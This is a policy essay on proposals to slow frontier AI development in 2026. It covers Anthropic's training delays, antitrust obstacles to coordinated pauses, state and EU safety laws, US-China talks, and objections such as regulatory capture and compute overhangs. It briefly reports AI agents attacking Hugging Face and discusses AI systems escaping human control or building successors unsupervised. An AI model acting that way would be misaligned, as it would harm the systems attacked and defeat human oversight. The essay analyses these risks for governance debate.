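Two weeks later, on 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework within a year for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). This was one official's request, so it has no signatories and imposes no limits. The deadline is very ambitious, given how long the talks on autonomous weapons took just to reach the drafting stage.

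### Anthropic slows down alone

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, turned the September plan into an outline for legislation. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists the essay's five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. The first three concern what companies know and disclose, and the last two would restrict how fast they develop AI.

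The speed limit requires someone to decide which uses of AI in AI research are dangerous. At one extreme, companies have used AI for years to filter data and make chips run more efficiently. At the other, an AI system might build its successor, which would build the next one, without any person intervening or understanding the process. Amodei considers this too dangerous for any company to attempt. He would use the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen, to separate dangerous uses from the rest.

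Anthropic also announced that it had, on its own, postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, and would postpone it again if it was not satisfied with its safety and security by then. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026), the delay helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

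Anthropic had also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model, on top of pausing the general release of new ones. OpenAI may have done something similar in the summer. Mowshowitz wrote in July that, according to Altman, the company had at least partly halted work so that it could fix misalignment problems. Such steps, taken without matching promises from rivals, are evidence against the idea that competition makes any slowdown impossible. Amodei called the pretraining delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. But the AI Futures Project's estimate of two or three days is a better guide to how much later dangerous capabilities will arrive.

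Anthropic's own waiting period is also only 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that such waits would delay a loss of control by 84 days (6 × 14), assuming that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the loss of control and that nothing else advances during the waits. By the same arithmetic, Amodei's recommended period would delay it by 360 to 540 days.

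Häggström thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. Amodei still considers a halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days roughly indicates how much more Anthropic would do if its rivals had to do the same. The comparison is rough because Anthropic describes the 14 days as an experiment and may extend them.

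Anthropic had also become a public company that month, so shareholders could now punish it for slowing down. But its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, possibly for other reasons.

### Could rivals legally agree to slow down?

Anthropic can delay its own models without asking anyone, but an agreement with OpenAI and Google to delay theirs too might break American competition law. In September Amodei called some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. The common limits that OpenAI proposed in November could raise the same legal problem.

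Felstead, who works at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains the problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which means weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal "per se", whatever the reasons for them. An agreement to restrict output is a standard example. If all the bakeries in a town agree to bake less bread, a court won't consider whether eating less bread would be good for their customers. An agreement between AI companies to stop developing and releasing models has the same form.

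Even under the rule of reason, safety might not be an acceptable defence. An American engineers' association once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) as contrary to the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition produces better results.

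A court might treat AI differently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who had no part in any sale. But companies that tested this would risk years of litigation and triple damages. If customers proved that a pause had cost them $2 billion, the companies would owe $6 billion. An administration could not remove this risk by promising not to sue, since state attorneys general and private customers can bring their own cases.

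The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead applies the law to the versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed:

| Arrangement | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself to pause | Low | There is no agreement |
| Each company hires the same auditor, whose findings trigger pauses | Moderate | The companies make no direct deal, but one company's failed test holds back another's products |
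| The companies sign an agreement to pause | High | They directly agree to restrict output |
| A law requires the pause | Very low | Obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Firm commitments, duties to notify one another, checks and penalties for cheating would let rivals trust a pause, but they would also create legal risk by helping to prove in court that the companies had made an agreement. Firms that slow down because each watches the other, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, may not need an agreement at all. Anthropic's delays are probably legally safe for this reason. However, if a company publicly offers to slow down if its rivals do, a lawyer might use the offer as evidence of an agreement.

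Felstead proposes two main remedies. First, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce competition law, could issue guidance on when they would judge a safety pause by the rule of reason. The agencies had already opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several responses asked for protection for safety work. Guidance would reassure companies but would not bind the courts. Second, Congress could do more by requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified danger thresholds.

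Felstead opposes a general exemption for AI companies because they could use it as cover for ordinary collusion. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

Competition law explains only part of the record, including why companies have been readier to sign documents about audits than about speed. Under that law, any company could still have adopted a longer waiting period on its own, and Congress could have imposed one on every company.

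### What the law already requires

Binding rules do exist, mostly because American states and the European Union acted while Congress did not. In September the lead sponsors of three state laws described recent incidents as "a warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). The main laws require companies to disclose and manage risks:

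| Law | Takes effect | What large developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Assess and reduce severe risks, secure their models, report serious incidents |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
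| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Meet duties similar to New York's, and undergo yearly independent audits from 2028 |

Illinois was the first state to require such audits, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). They resemble the third layer of the White House accord, but a company can't drop them when they become inconvenient. This suggests that voluntary promises can become firmer when companies try out a practice and a legislature then requires it of all of them.

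None of these laws forbids companies from training more capable models. They can still slow companies a little, since a company that has to publish a safety framework and report its failures may take more care. Penalties are often small. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the New York law applies to developers with revenue above $500 million and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. That fine is therefore at most 0.2% of any covered developer's yearly revenue.

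The European Union has stronger powers. It can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model from the European market. Its strictest rules apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, so they cover many models that California's definition now misses. But an order to withdraw a model from Europe would not stop an American company from training it in Texas and using it there to build the next one.

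A federal law could reach that company. Amodei wants one based on the five principles, as a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his further condition that companies that comply should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Calls for new restrictions are growing, but Democrats would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

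### Talks between the United States and China

A federal law would not stop Chinese developers, so Amodei's third step matters most for the strong claim. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks about AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement restricts one use of AI but does not limit how capable AI can become.

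The 2026 talks were partly about a commercial dispute. American officials accuse Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale by training their own models on the American models' answers. Chinese officials defended the practice in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The two governments may find it hard to negotiate limits on AI while the American government believes Chinese companies are stealing American models.

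In September, during a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. The hotline could keep either government from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack. It could also give both governments evidence of the same danger, which might help them agree on limits later. But neither government has to reveal how capable its systems are, let alone slow their development.

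Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China while keeping its controls on exports of advanced chips. The controls help preserve the American lead, which gives American companies more room to slow down, but they may make a treaty harder to reach if Zaidi and Dafoe are right that equals can strike a fair bargain more easily. The companies are also divided over China. Parekh writes that Amodei and Huang, who both signed the White House accord, have been on opposite sides all year.

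The Cold War may be a useful comparison. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not agree on their first limits on long-range missiles until 1972.

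## Could cooperation do more harm than the race?

Some people agree that racing to build a superintelligence is dangerous but think an agreement to slow down would be worse. They worry about who would gain from it, who would enforce it and what everyone else would lose during the slowdown.

### Would slowing down give China the lead?

Dario Amodei wants American companies to slow down, but by no more than their lead over China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his two reasons for this limit from his September essay. The first is that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are working to prevent. The second is that even if those projects avoided the risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

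In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that with a two-year lead over China, American developers could perhaps spend six months making their systems safe. If the two countries were level, the developers would have to fear both that China's AI was unsafe and that China would use it to dominate them, "a very bad dilemma where there are no options". The AI Futures Project estimates that the actual lead is four to eight months. Spending the same share of that lead on safety, a quarter, would give developers one to two months.

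The gap in chips is much wider. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei's total computing capacity will be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The Decoder reports that, according to Anthropic, Chinese developers stay close anyway by smuggling chips, renting American computing power in foreign data centres, and using thousands of fake accounts to collect American models' answers and train on them. Bauschard adds that, by available estimates, the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, though the number of data centres is a poor measure of the computing power inside them.

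Anthropic would therefore lengthen the lead by holding China back. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, called access to advanced chips the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Anthropic has also described two scenarios for 2028, one in which democracies have a commanding lead and one in which China is close behind, and wants tighter controls on chips and copying to bring about the first. But a longer lead makes AI safer only if the leaders use it to work on safety, and they could use it to build more capable models instead.

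Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and working drones. A company could take the lead in September and lose it in October. To show that a lead is dangerous, someone has to name an ability that one side would have, explain why the other couldn't counter it, and show that the advantage would last. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly questions the idea that whoever reaches AGI first wins, which underlies American chip controls.

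Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that it would obey the Chinese state. This is a little unfair, because Amodei's two reasons cover both cases. The weaker part of Amodei's argument is his suggestion that American companies are carefully preventing the alignment risks, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were OpenAI's.

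The strength of the objection depends on how bad a Chinese lead would be compared with losing control of AI. Suppose a slowdown would cut the chance of losing control from 20% to 15% but raise the chance of a Chinese lead from 10% to 30%. The slowdown is worthwhile if a Chinese lead would be less than a quarter as bad as losing control. Someone who thinks losing control means human extinction will probably accept that trade, while someone who expects a recoverable disaster may not.

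A large American lead is also dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort before the lead became permanent. An American slowdown, by contrast, would also slow the Chinese developers who learn from American models.

None of this counts against an agreement that includes China. Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* on 7 December that Amodei would support a pause in frontier development only if it were global, verifiable and included China. A week earlier Amodei had called pausing infeasible and undesirable. The two statements are compatible if nobody can yet verify such a freeze, but the later one leaves more room for a treaty.

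### Would an agreement protect the biggest companies?

Economists call it "regulatory capture" when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. According to Fortune (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen said that big AI companies wanted "a government-protected cartel", with rules that only firms with fleets of lawyers could follow. If obeying a rule costs $20 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company with $100 billion in revenue and 40% for a start-up with $50 million.

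*Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) discusses what would happen if a handful of frontier laboratories came to dominate AI. Horowitz, Andreessen's business partner, believes that open models, which anyone can download and modify, are critical for security, innovation and competition. A limit on AI would probably restrict such models first, since nobody can recall them after release. The two investors' firm, Andreessen Horowitz, proposed in its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026) that competition regulators should decide which collaborations between companies to protect based partly on the companies' market power and the concentration of their industry. An agreement among the leading AI developers would do badly on both criteria.

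Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, so it has an interest in this argument. Joe Lonsdale's interest is more mixed. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reports that Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir and an investor in Anthropic, fears that the safety rules Anthropic and OpenAI promote could create an oligopoly. An oligopoly that included Anthropic would presumably make him richer.

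Critics of big business make a similar complaint. The writer Cory Doctorow argued in 2023 that people who fear superintelligence and people who want to build it quickly share an exaggerated belief in AI's power, and that their quarrel distracts from the harm AI companies already do. That belief looks much less exaggerated after what AI achieved in 2026. But even if the danger is real, a company can profit from it by persuading governments that it is the one to trust with handling the danger.

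Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but points out that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that all the proposals would benefit Anthropic. Karpf is particularly sceptical of evaluators who work inside the company. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator who earns a fifth of that will eventually apply for one, and one who earns as much probably depends on the same investors as Anthropic. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron until Enron's fraud came to light. Karpf thinks bank supervisors do better because a government sends them and can impose severe fines.

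Horowitz and Karpf fear the same companies, but Horowitz wants fewer restrictions so that others can compete, while Karpf wants the government to write and enforce the rules. Karpf's criticism therefore supports a stricter kind of cooperation, in which companies don't choose or pay their own inspectors.

Whether a rule protects the leaders also depends on what it limits. Paperwork hurts small firms most, which is one reason for New York to exempt smaller developers. A limit on the most capable models stops the leaders first and gives everyone behind them time to catch up. But once they have caught up, the same limit keeps them from overtaking the leaders. Thompson (2026) points out in *Frontier Overhangs* that the leading laboratories may sincerely want pacing and also find it strategically useful.

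David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, says companies that ask for pacing are free to slow down now. The AI Daily Brief reports the same complaint about the employees' July statement, that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself.

This doesn't answer the collective-action problem, because the players in a prisoner's dilemma are always free to hold back. A company that holds back alone gets the worst result, and its freedom to do so doesn't help it reach the better result, where all the companies hold back. The companies would need an agreement to do that, and competition law might forbid it.

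Sacks does have a point about smaller sacrifices. Anthropic postponed a training run without waiting for its rivals, so others could presumably do something similar. If a company asks for a law but takes none of the steps it could reasonably take alone, people have good reason to doubt its motives.

### Could the enforcer become a tyrant?

An authority that stopped everyone from building a superintelligence would have to monitor the world's advanced chips, and perhaps researchers too. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that a control apparatus strong enough to enforce a pause could move the world in a totalitarian direction. Bostrom compares several ways to pause:

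| Who pauses | Advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer, using up its lead | Needs no regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up | The lead may be only a few months |
| One country, by order of its government | Can last longer | Bureaucracy, and abuse of power by the government |
| Every country, under a strict ban | Leaves no country where the work can continue | A ban that never ends, and an enforcer with global reach |
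| The United States and China, for a fixed period | Inspectors need only check that the largest data centres are idle | Gains limited time |

A national pause might exempt the armed forces. AI development would then move from companies to the military, where the public would see less of it and the work might focus more on weapons. Bostrom thinks this could also make it easier for a small group to use AI to seize power. A global ban that included the military would avoid this danger, but it would need a stronger enforcer.

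A ban could also last much longer than anyone intended. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who has decided to swim but hesitates at the edge of cold water. On the day they planned to lift the ban, the danger is immediate and the benefits are still some way off, so they postpone it, and they do the same the next time. Competition would normally end these delays, but a single international body would have no competitors.

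If the United States and China ran the system, they could also keep superintelligence from every other country and later decide to build it themselves, and it is unclear who could stop them. That arrangement would be even more unequal than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because a superintelligence might invent most of what came after it, and countries without one could fall behind in everything.

But a race could concentrate power even more. The winners might own an obedient superintelligence, with no treaty limiting how they used it. An inspectorate that can enter large data centres has far less power, and governments can restrict it further. They could let one body inspect and another decide on penalties, give smaller countries a vote, and make the agreement expire unless its members renew it.

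These safeguards work best for a short agreement covering large data centres. The longer a ban lasts, the fewer chips a dangerous project needs, and the more people the enforcer has to watch. The objection is therefore much stronger against a ban lasting decades than against a pause of a year or two.

### How many lives would a delay cost?

An aligned superintelligence might cure most diseases, so a delay would mean the deaths of people it could have saved. Amodei feels this personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

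Bostrom has tried to weigh these deaths against the risk. About 170,000 people die every day. People now alive can expect to live about 40 more years on average, or about 1,400 if a superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, and x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more expected years whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

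Cooperation would usually mean launching later, which would do much less harm than never launching. If the risk today is 20%, launching now gives each person 0.8 × 1,400, or 1,120, expected years. Bostrom's model assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, to represent a remaining life of 40 years. Waiting a year would give each person about 1,162 years if safety work cut the risk to 15%, but only about 1,107 if it cut the risk to 19%. Waiting the year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 2 percentage points.

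Even this overstates the harm of a short delay. The 170,000 deaths a day add up to 62 million a year, which is about 0.75% of the world's population, not 2.5%. Launching now with a 20% risk of extinction would save at most 80% of those people, or about 50 million. Each percentage point of extinction risk equals 83 million expected deaths, so a year's delay would save at least as many lives as it loses if it lowered the risk by about 0.6 percentage points.

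Bostrom also works out how long to wait if safety work removes the same proportion of the remaining risk every year. Let p be the risk at the start, m the yearly death rate now, n the death rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which the risk falls. The best delay is then (1/r) × ln[p(m + r)/(m − n)], or zero if that is negative. With a starting risk of 20% and Bostrom's death rates, the formula gives:

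| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 20% |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 10% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1% |

A long delay is not worthwhile if safety work is very slow, because waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, or if it is very fast, because the work is soon finished. With the real death rate of 0.75%, the best delay in the second row rises to 8.6 years. That is probably too long, because the people alive today will become more likely to die as they age, so the best delay lies between the second row's figure and 8.6 years.

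These results depend on whose lives count. Bostrom deliberately considers only people who are already alive, and notes that even very long delays can be worthwhile for someone who also values all the people who might live later. Among people alive today, an early launch suits a sick 80-year-old, who has little to lose, better than a healthy 20-year-old, who has time to wait. Few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, although the bet leaves their expected years of life unchanged. When Bostrom allows for this reluctance, the best delays become somewhat longer.

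If AI could protect people from other dangers, delaying it would also leave them exposed to those dangers for longer. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) argues that delay increases the total risk to humanity when the risk from AI is low compared with other risks, such as engineered organisms, and reduces it when the risk from AI is comparatively high. For example, if dangers that AI could remove had a 0.2% chance of destroying humanity each year, a year's delay would have to lower the risk from AI by about 0.2 percentage points to offset them.

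Bostrom's slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning that developers should build AGI quickly, then pause before using it widely. Researchers would learn most in the first months after AGI existed, because they could test the system itself. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. But he also observes that nobody is clearly ahead and that any lead is a matter of months. A developer with so small a lead could not pause for a year without being overtaken, unless its rivals agreed to pause too. So even people who worry greatly about the harm of delay have a reason to want an agreement ready in time for that pause.

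### Could a pause backfire?

During a pause in training, factories can keep making chips and researchers can keep finding better methods. This buildup, called an "overhang", becomes available to developers all at once when the pause ends. If the supply of chips doubles every year, and better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then after a three-year pause developers could train a model with 64 times (8 × 8) as much effective computing power as before. Without the pause, they would have reached that level through a series of models and could have learned from the failures of each.

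Governments could reduce this danger by lifting the limit in stages. If they let effective computing power grow fourfold every six months, it would reach 64 times the old level in three steps. They could also limit the number of chips, or slow development rather than stop it completely, so that people kept learning from new models. But the larger the overhang, the more a developer could gain by breaking the agreement early. In Bostrom's extreme case, a pause lasts until anyone can build a dangerous system on a home computer, and nobody can enforce the pause any longer.

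A pause can also shift development to less careful people. Suppose careful developers have a 60% chance of finishing first and a 10% chance of causing a disaster if they do, while careless ones have a 40% chance of finishing first and a 30% chance of causing a disaster if they do. The total risk is 6% + 12%, or 18%. If only the careful developers pause, and their chance of finishing first falls to 10%, the total risk rises to 28%. If everyone pauses and both groups use the time to halve their chance of causing a disaster, the total risk falls from 18% to 9%.

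Amodei thinks that a careful company also loses influence when it falls behind. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei is describing his own company's success, but this is a plausible way for a leading company to improve its rivals' behaviour.

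Bad timing can also do harm. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help more. The public may also stop believing the warnings if nobody heeds a call for a pause and no disaster follows. The record so far is more encouraging. Developers ignored the open letter of 2023 and no catastrophe followed, yet more than 1,300 people signed the employees' statement on pacing three years later.

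### Which objections apply to every kind of cooperation?

Developers can share safety research, warn one another about incidents and let outsiders inspect their models without delaying cures for diseases, giving China the lead or creating a world authority. They might turn this cooperation to their own advantage, but that danger is small if they publish what they learn for everyone to use.

Any agreement that slows AI down also delays its benefits, however well governments design it. This is a strong objection to waiting for decades, but a weak one to waiting for a year if that makes AI noticeably safer. The other objections depend on the design. China could take the lead if American companies slow down alone for too long, or if China can cheat. The leading companies could capture an agreement if they write the rules and pay the inspectors. An agreement that limits training but not chips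 or research lets an overhang build up, which is dangerous if the agreement ends suddenly.

Changing an agreement to meet one objection can strengthen another. An agreement has to include nearly everyone and allow intrusive inspections to keep China and careless developers from going ahead, and it may also have to restrict chips and research to prevent an overhang. Each of these changes gives the enforcer more power. A short agreement needs a less powerful enforcer and leads to fewer deaths, but it leaves less time to learn how to control a superintelligence.
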